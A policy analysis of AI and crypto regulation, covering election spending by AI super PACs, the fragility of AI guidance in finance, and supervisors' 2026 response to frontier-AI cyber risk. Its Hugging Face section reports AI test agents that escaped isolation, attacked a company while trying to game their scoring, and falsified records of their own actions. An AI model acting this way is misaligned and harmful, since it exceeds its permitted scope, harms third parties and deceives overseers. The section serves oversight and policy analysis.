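AI companies and investors copied the crypto industry's model in August 2025 with Leading the Future, which opposes what it sees as burdensome AI regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded both this group and the crypto one, and the strategist Josh Vlasto worked for both. Another network, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic and supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

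Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost in June, a success for Leading the Future, but he said the money had "served to elevate the issue of AI". By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

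Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and the groups' biggest general election bet failed in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation. The news site Transformer also judged that pro-safety groups had done well (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

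White (2026) counted crypto and AI groups together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and found that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, a later analysis, White (2026) notes that the groups went undefeated in races they were always going to win, so a high overall success rate means little.

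The losses don't prove that voters rejected the industries either. Democrats won almost everywhere, and many of the losing candidates would have lost even without AI companies' support. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in some important races, but Transformer thought AI had decided few votes outside local contests. The results are better evidence of the strategy's limits. Fairshake could frighten politicians only while they believed it could end their careers, and Brown's return to the Senate gives them less reason to believe that.

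### Correction or capture

Atkins describes the 2025 reversal as a correction. In his view, the SEC had applied rules from the 1930s to assets they did not fit, invited companies to register without offering a workable way to do so, and pushed investment abroad. Some evidence supports him. The appeals court found that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write rules, and the FDIC's Inspector General found that the agency had left banks waiting without a timetable. Both findings predate the new leadership and came from people whose jobs did not depend on the crypto industry's donations.

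Critics see regulatory capture, because Atkins had advised the industry before he became its regulator and the industry had just spent heavily on the election. The president's family also has crypto businesses, and the OCC approved a bank charter for one of them, World Liberty Trust Company, according to Crypto Research Regulation Lab. None of this proves that anyone traded a decision for money. An industry that believes regulators are treating it unfairly would also spend heavily on elections.

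It was reasonable to end a system that left banks waiting indefinitely for a reply, because an outside reviewer had already found the fault. The SEC's decision to drop the Coinbase case permanently is harder to defend. A judge had allowed most of the case to proceed in March 2024, and the SEC said its decision was not based on the merits. If the agency thought the law was unclear, it could have asked the court to pause the case while it wrote rules, and kept the option of resuming it.

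### How easily AI measures could go

The table shows what it would take to withdraw some of the present measures on AI in finance.

| Measure | Legal form | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| SEC officials' remarks on what companies should tell investors about AI | Speech | Another official takes a different view |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | Guidance | The OCC publishes a new bulletin |
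| Revised model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Guidance from three agencies | Any of the three withdraws from it |
| Britain's Consumer Duty | Rule | The FCA consults the public and changes it |
| Duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the US | Statute, with details in a rule | Congress repeals the duty; an agency can change the details |
| Britain's regime for critical third parties | Statute and rules | Parliament repeals it, or the Treasury designates no one |
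| EU AI Act | Statute | The European Parliament and the member states amend it |

Most measures written specifically for AI are near the top of the table and could disappear as fast as the crypto letters did. The consequences would be milder, because older law would still apply. If the OCC withdrew its AI framework, a bank that refuses someone a loan would still have to give that person specific reasons. But examiners would lose a useful list of questions, and banks would again have to guess what examiners might ask.

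Fewer other rules cover agentic AI, because the model risk guidance excludes it. If the OCC's framework were no longer in force, national banks would have little in writing on how to control an agent that moves money, apart from general duties to operate safely.

Lawmakers can also weaken statutes. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* reports that by May 2026 lawmakers had agreed to postpone its toughest duties, some until 2028. AI systems in use before the new deadlines get special treatment, so companies have more time to build practices that will be hard to change later. Paech also points to federal efforts to override state AI laws in the US. A state's own regulators can't easily undo a state statute, but Congress can displace it with a federal one.

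A government can also let a law lapse by not using it. Britain's regime for critical third parties was fully in force for a year without the Treasury designating a single supplier. A statutory deadline, or a duty on the Treasury to explain publicly why it had not designated a major supplier, would have made this inaction harder.

International bodies have even fewer ways to hold countries to rules on AI than they had on crypto. The FSB's twelve AI practices are optional, so a country that ignores them is not breaking a commitment. For crypto, the FSB could at least publish a table of which countries had acted, and the Basel Committee could do the same for its bank capital standard. The FSB could ask its members every year which of the AI practices their examiners check. This would not oblige anyone to act, but publishing the answers would show banks and legislators which supervisors had done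 nothing.

### The cost of lasting supervision

Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, looked to finance for lessons on governing digital companies. They used eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). They identify six problems:

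- Companies know more than their supervisors.
- Authorities fail to recognise risks that spread through a whole system.
- Rules do not keep up with the market.
- Late action is harder because businesses have grown around the gap.
- Rules may not achieve what they were meant to.
- Countries do not coordinate.

They conclude that governing digital companies will take resources on the scale of the reforms after 2008. Paech explains that those reforms worked, where they did, because governments paid for new powers, better data, skilled supervisors and permanent arrangements for cooperation. The FSB, one such arrangement, dates from 2009. Paech thinks the digital economy may need more, because its risks move faster and its companies are at least as capable as the banks were.

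Crypto supports part of this argument. American regulators had almost no new money or laws for overseeing it, so they relied on measures they could adopt quickly, and their successors reversed those measures just as quickly. The Clarity Act would give most of the work to the CFTC, a small agency that would be unable to use most of its new powers without a much larger budget.

The 2008 comparison is less encouraging about how long commitment lasts. In 2018 Congress relaxed the post-crisis rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size. After the bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser approach following that change was partly to blame. Paech calls the failure comparatively orderly and says it was handled with procedures prepared in advance. This is generous, since the government decided over a weekend to guarantee deposits far above the insurance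 limit. Governments also spent on the post-2008 scale after a disaster that had already cost the public enormously, and they have rarely found such sums for a danger that most voters have not yet felt.

Case studies can show how supervisors failed, but not how much money would have prevented the failure. Not every part of AI needs the same commitment. Paech observes that financial supervisors were able to agree on stability as a goal after 2008, whereas governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression online. For a bank's use of AI, the existing goals of keeping banks sound and treating customers fairly still apply, and supervisors already have staff and powers. They could start by collecting the data they lack.

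Paech and Cohen want rules that adapt as the technology changes, but it is hard to write rules that do this and also survive an election. MiCA was durable but had no provisions on crypto lending, and AI guidance written into a statute in 2024 would already be out of date. Legislators can avoid this by setting the duty in the statute and leaving the details to the agency. A law could require large banks to report regularly on the AI models they depend on, fund the staff who read the reports, and let the agency revise the form each year. A new agency head could then shorten the form, but would need a vote in the legislature to stop collecting it.

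## Responding to the risks of frontier AI

Most financial rules and guidance on AI deal with systems that financial firms choose to use. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can also harm a bank that has never used it. A criminal could use such a model to break into many banks in the same week, or a developer's own agents could attack a company that nobody had told them to interact with. Financial supervisors spent much of 2026 deciding what to do about these dangers, mostly with powers that apply only to the firms they license.

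### Why Mythos alarmed bank supervisors

Anthropic's Mythos, a model that bank supervisors were discussing by April 2026, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which banks use widely. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, cites this figure in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), which answers questions from the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar leap.

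A software flaw does little harm if the maker repairs it before an attacker uses it. Frontier AI can speed up attacks, according to the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. People who found a flaw usually told the maker, who often had 90 days to produce a repair, or patch, before the flaw became public. Human experts took days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, which a frontier model can do in minutes or hours.

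Suppose a bank needs ten days to test and install a patch, and attackers start work on the flaw when the patch comes out. If they need eight days to exploit it, the bank is exposed for two days, but if they need only two hours, it is exposed for almost ten days.

A separate problem is that patches may arrive faster than a bank can install them. A bank that can install 100 a month but receives 150 will have 300 left to install after six months. It could go faster by testing less, but a badly tested patch can itself bring down a payment system. Bailey therefore warns that frontier AI could become a threat to financial stability even if no criminal uses it.

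In July Bailey still saw several limits on attackers. The models had demonstrated their capabilities mainly in test environments and had difficulty operating reliably and covertly in the real world. They were expensive to use at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the strongest versions. He did not expect these limits to last. The Bank of England's July financial stability report cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Counting from April, that would put a freely available equivalent of Mythos between August and December 2026.

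The real world was less of an obstacle than Bailey thought. Two days after he signed his letter, OpenAI's agents began attacking a real company. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to the Reuters article *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

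### From a meeting in April to questions in October

| Date in 2026 | Instrument | What it asked, and of whom |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meeting called by the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve's chair | The largest US banks discussed Mythos; no published requirement |
| 15 May | Joint statement by the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury | UK financial firms should prepare for faster attacks under existing rules |
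| 7 July | Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* | Firms should act on the May statement; authorities should review whether recovery standards are high enough |
| 7 July | European Systemic Risk Board warning | EU financial authorities should reflect the risk in their supervision |
| 7 July | European Central Bank letter | The euro area's largest banks should submit an action plan by 31 October |
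| 31 August | Letter from the FSB's chair | G20 authorities should support the safe release of models; financial firms should be able to recover |
| October | Private questions from supervisors | US banks should explain how they use and control advanced AI |

The quickest of these instruments was a meeting. Bowman said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had brought the largest banks together to discuss what Mythos meant for cybersecurity. But banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to the model, because a bank without it may learn of its own security flaws later than a competitor that has it, and perhaps later than an attacker.

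In the May statement, the FCA and its partners told boards to understand the risks of frontier AI and to spend accordingly, especially on old systems whose makers no longer support them. They also told firms to install patches faster, know which outside and open-source software they depend on, consider automated defences, and be able to recover quickly. According to a footnote, the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret the existing rules. A firm that ignored the statement would struggle to show after an attack that it had taken reasonable care.

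The Bank of England set out three possible futures in July. In the best, defenders stay ahead of attackers but must patch constantly and depend more on a few AI developers. In the second, large firms cope, but a failure at a shared supplier hits many of them at once. In the worst, attackers get the best models quickly, banks adapt slowly, and disruption spreads through payments and trading.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) was more pessimistic. Its board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, because a bank has to keep its services running while it repairs them. It also worries that most leading developers are outside the EU. If only some countries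 or banks get early access to new models, the others will be easier targets, and an attack on a weak bank can harm the strong ones connected to it.

The European Central Bank's letter to bank chief executives was the most demanding measure of the year. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank for a plan with concrete measures, funding, named responsibilities and deadlines. Banks also had to promptly address security weaknesses that earlier inspections had found. Supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank, compare the plans and share their conclusions with the banks. To free up staff, the European Central Bank moved its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September to February. This trade-off is sensible, although it delays the supervisor's regular data by five months while the risk is changing fast.

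The EU's three supervisory agencies followed with a joint statement that suggests actions but creates no new obligations, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI* (2026).

In his letter to the G20 as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Bailey looked beyond financial firms and asked authorities around the world to help make sure that developers release AI models safely and that people use them responsibly (summarised in Financial Stability Board, 2026). Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quotes his warning that these risks "will not respect national borders". But the FSB cannot instruct governments, and the finance ministers and central bank governors who received the letter mostly do not regulate AI developers.

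By October supervisors were examining banks again. Anand and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve and two other top American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An anonymous executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months, which suggests that concern was not limited to supervisors. A Chinese news summary, 中财网's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), adds that regulators were mainly collecting information and had issued no binding new rules.

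American examiners may also find it harder to insist on improvements than they did a few years ago. Bowman has been directing the Federal Reserve's supervisors to focus on material financial risks. A bank that patches its software slowly may not have lost any money yet, so an examiner could struggle to show that the risk is material. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, cited AI-enabled threats when she asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. State attorneys general had gone to Congress in September. Federal agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes the attorneys general as wanting the opposite.

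### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack grew out of that search. It seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside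 their task, but they still joined it. Some also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

No financial supervisor had any authority over the source of the attack. If the target had been a bank, its supervisor could have examined the bank's defences and ordered it to improve them, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests or hand over its records. The CFTC had been in a similar position with FTX. It could inspect LedgerX but not the exchange where customers' money was disappearing.

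Outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI invited them. The three researchers spent six days at its offices and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later intrusion into its own systems, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

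The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A bank examiner has less reason to worry about this, because a bank cannot refuse the next examination.

### The old habits against the new danger

The table applies the four questions about reach, market size, reversibility and warning to the main habits supervisors used with crypto. Here "the source" means whoever develops the model or uses it to attack.

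| Habit | Does it reach the source? | Does it work without a large market? | Does it help before harm that nobody can undo? | Does it give early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the size of the market | No | No | No | Very little |
| Technology neutrality | Only if the source is a supervised firm | Yes | Yes, if firms already comply | No |
| Guidance | Only if the source is a supervised firm | Yes | Yes, if firms prepare in time | Some, from firms' answers |
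| Sandboxes | Only firms that volunteer | Yes | Partly, because trials are small | Of common faults, seldom of rare ones |
| Licensing | No, because developers need no financial licence | Yes | Yes, if conditions apply early enough | Yes, if examiners can inspect |
| Containment | No | Yes | Partly, by limiting how far it spreads | No |
| Fraud enforcement | Yes, if a developer misleads investors | Yes | No, it comes afterwards | A little, if it makes safety claims more reliable |

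Of the methods regulators used for crypto, tracking the size of the market works worst for frontier AI. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model, which had no customers, so a supervisor tracking sales would have seen no sign of it. The Bank of England instead monitors how capable the models are becoming, how quickly attackers get them, and how quickly firms adapt. It could measure how quickly firms adapt by asking large banks each month how many days they take to install an urgent patch. If the average stays at ten days while the time attackers need to exploit a flaw falls to hours, the risk is rising regardless of AI companies' revenue.

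Waiting for the excitement to pass is no safer. Tokens stopped attracting new victims when people lost interest in them, but existing AI models would work just as well after a crash in AI shares, and a criminal who had downloaded one could keep using it. Frontier AI also differs from the ledger bought by ASX, the Australian exchange, which never did the job it was bought for, whereas frontier models have caused alarm because they can find flaws.

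Technology neutrality is more useful. A bank has to restore payments after an attack whether a person or a model wrote the code, so supervisors could act without a new law. Buch told banks that AI did not create "entirely new risks" but greatly increased the speed and scale of existing ones. That is less true of the financial system as a whole than of a single attack, because recovery plans that work when one bank fails may not work when ten fail together. American supervisors have moved away from neutrality by asking whether a model is Chinese. They may have good reasons, such as the danger that a supplier in a rival country cuts off service, but a bank should be able to answer questions about the same danger from an American supplier.

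Authorities issued guidance quickly, with the UK's published about a month after the American meeting. The FDIC's crypto letters had left each bank to guess what would satisfy its supervisor. The European Central Bank avoided this fault, because banks that see the conclusions from all the action plans can tell whether their own is weak. But almost every document went to firms that might be attacked, and hardly any went to the firms whose models might make an attack possible.

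Testing frontier AI in a sandbox carries an additional risk, because the test itself can lead to harm. The Hugging Face attack began in a test. A supervisor planning a trial of a bank's AI agent therefore has to ask how to keep the agent inside the trial and who would notice if it got out, as well as the usual question of how to measure the results. Simulations can answer some questions more safely. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, in which language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. This lets central banks observe how large numbers of these systems behave together, which a trial with one firm cannot show.

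Licensing would apply to AI developers only if a legislature required it. For now, the closest equivalent is the reverse, in which a developer with a dangerous model decides which banks are trustworthy enough to use it. Bailey is right that some restriction is necessary, because releasing the model to everyone would also help attackers. But this lets a private company choose which parts of the financial system can defend themselves best. A developer may reasonably start with the customers it knows, whereas a supervisor would also consider a small payment company whose failure would stop thousands of shops from taking cards.

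Fraud law can punish a developer that lies to investors about its safety tests, but it is of little use when the developer does not know what its AI agents are doing.

### Recovering together

Containment needs the most adjustment. Capital cannot restart a bank's computers, so a bank needs a separate way to keep operating or to rebuild its systems. The Bank of England is considering whether systems that are critical to the country should meet a higher recovery standard. It mentions a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything from scratch in an isolated environment, and a "stand-in facility", which provides a minimum service while the main system is down. For example, customers might be able to pay by card and withdraw cash but not apply for a loan.

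Both would be expensive, and a bank might never need them. But they work against unforeseen attacks, because the bank can offer a basic service without first knowing how the attacker got in. They help less with stolen data, which a bank cannot get back by rebuilding its computers.

Supervisors also need to test banks together. Suppose ten banks have contracts with the same specialist company to rebuild their systems after an attack, and the company has three teams. Each bank runs its own test, gets a team and passes. If all ten are attacked in the same week, seven have to wait. The Bank of England plans to give more weight in its cyber stress tests to disruption at several firms at once. This could reveal such a shortage before a real attack happens.

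The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Linklaters reports that the EU's agencies have started asking the suppliers they list as critical how they find and reduce these risks. In Britain, Bailey expected the Treasury to designate its first critical third parties within days of his July letter. He also warned that some important technology companies would remain below the threshold for designation.

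Supplier regimes often don't cover open-source software at all. A volunteer may maintain a small program that hundreds of banks use, without having a contract with any of them. A supervisor then has nobody to designate or fine, much as it sometimes could find no issuer behind a crypto token. Banks or public authorities could pay people to repair the most important programs, which would probably achieve more than sending each bank another letter telling it to check them.

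Incident reports could help supervisors notice an attack while it is spreading, if they include the right information. EU law already requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI developers to log cases in which their agents misbehave, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation. The two kinds of report would complement each other, because a bank often cannot tell which model caused the damage and a developer may not know who was harmed. Authorities that received both and could compare them might find that unexplained intrusions at three banks had the same cause.

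Some of the danger lies outside finance. A bank with generators can keep working for a while without mains electricity, but its supervisor cannot make the power company patch its software. The Bank of England hopes that a bill before Parliament will strengthen cybersecurity in sectors such as energy and telecommunications. Financial supervisors have no role if an attack closes a hospital but does not affect any bank.

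### Are the existing tools enough?

The events of 2026 give some support to Harker's view that examiners can rely on the tools they already have. The European Central Bank could demand action plans from every large bank in the euro area within four months because existing law on operational resilience already covered cyberattacks. Britain has been building its own framework since 2013. Cyberattacks were also a recognised threat before the latest models appeared, when 82 per cent of respondents to a Bank of England survey named them among the five biggest risks to the British financial system.

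But the authorities that use these tools are less confident in them than Harker is. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that there is currently "no fully effective mitigation framework available" if many institutions are attacked at once. The Bank of England is asking whether its own recovery standards are still high enough. Existing tools are probably enough to examine one bank's use of an AI agent, which is Harker's subject, but they may not be enough to deal with an attack on many banks through a shared program.

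### A race that supervisors are losing

*How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, by the London School of Economics economist Jon Danielsson, argues that supervisors are in an AI "arms race" with the firms they oversee and look set to lose it. It builds on his research with Andreas Uthemann into AI and financial crises. Danielsson reasons that banks usually try to make a profit, but in a crisis they try to survive, and those that sell assets or withdraw money first lose least. AI systems can detect trouble and act on it faster than people can. Each system may also treat the others' sales as further evidence of trouble and sell too. Banks are even more likely to move together if many of them buy their systems from the same few companies and train them on similar data. A crisis that once took days could be over in minutes, before supervisors have time to meet.

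Danielsson also argues that supervisors cannot use fines, bonuses and reputation to influence an algorithm as they do a banker. The bank is supposed to control the algorithm on the supervisor's behalf, but Danielsson says the bank cannot properly explain how the algorithm reaches its decisions.

Danielsson's account of a crisis is convincing as a warning, but the conditions it describes do not fully exist yet. The Bank of England finds that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let it trade by itself. Danielsson would answer that competition will soon push firms to let it trade more, and the Bank accepts that this could happen if the systems start to outperform older models.

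The argument about punishment is weaker. A supervisor can fine the bank instead of trying to deter the software, and the bank can put the software under limits that it cannot change. A separate, simple program could block any sale above a certain size until a person approves it, without anyone having to understand how the AI makes decisions. This would slow the bank down in a crisis, however, and no bank wants to be the only one with slow software, so the supervisor would have to impose the limit on all of them.

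Danielsson's remedies vary in quality:

- **Better monitoring.** Authorities should record which departments of each bank use AI, for what, and who supplied it. This would be cheap and would show where many firms depend on the same system.
- **Direct links.** A supervisor's AI could put questions to a bank's AI and see how it would react to a shock. The results would be useful if the system behaves in the test as it does in a real crisis, which the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their scoring gives some reason to doubt.
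- **Shared training.** Authorities in several countries could train one model, each on its own confidential data, and exchange only the model's internal numbers. Danielsson thinks nobody could recover the data from them. That is too confident, because neural networks can memorise individual records.
- **Automatic lending.** A central bank could release money by computer as soon as a run starts. This might stop banks from selling everything at once, but a bank that counts on automatic help has less reason to keep cash of its own, and an attacker who could fake a run might trigger the payments.

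The comparison to a race fits some of a supervisor's work better than the rest. An authority needs systems as fast as the banks' to intervene in a ten-minute crisis, but it can check at an ordinary pace that banks keep isolated backups.

### A supervisor for developers

Even a financial authority with excellent AI of its own could not have gone into OpenAI in July and asked to see the records. Another body would need that power, and the EU has gone furthest towards creating it. The European Systemic Risk Board notes that the EU's AI Act puts stricter rules on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their developers have to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Elsewhere, many countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports.

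Opponents of a supervisor for AI developers have good arguments. Most of the people who could judge a frontier model work for the developers, at salaries a public body would find hard to match. A national authority cannot inspect a laboratory in another country, and no authority can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Small developers might be unable to afford to comply with the rules, which would leave banks even more dependent on a few large developers. Customers might also take a licence as proof that a model is safe, as some FTX customers probably trusted the exchange because it held licences.

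These objections limit what such a supervisor could achieve, but there is still a case for having one. It would reach the companies that build the most capable closed models, which generally appear before comparable open ones. A delay of four to eight months is long enough for banks to repair many flaws if they learn about them early enough. The supervisor would not need to predict everything a model might do. It could begin with the powers that bank examiners routinely have to enter without an invitation, choose which records to read, and report without the company's permission.

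The timing of the supervisor's rules would matter as much as its powers. Bailey's letter to the G20 concerns the release and deployment of models, but a check before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because one of the models behind the attack had not yet been released. Developers would have to contain their agents, and report any escape, from the time they first run a capable model with network access. The supervisor could then warn its colleagues in finance, who know which banks and suppliers have to act first.
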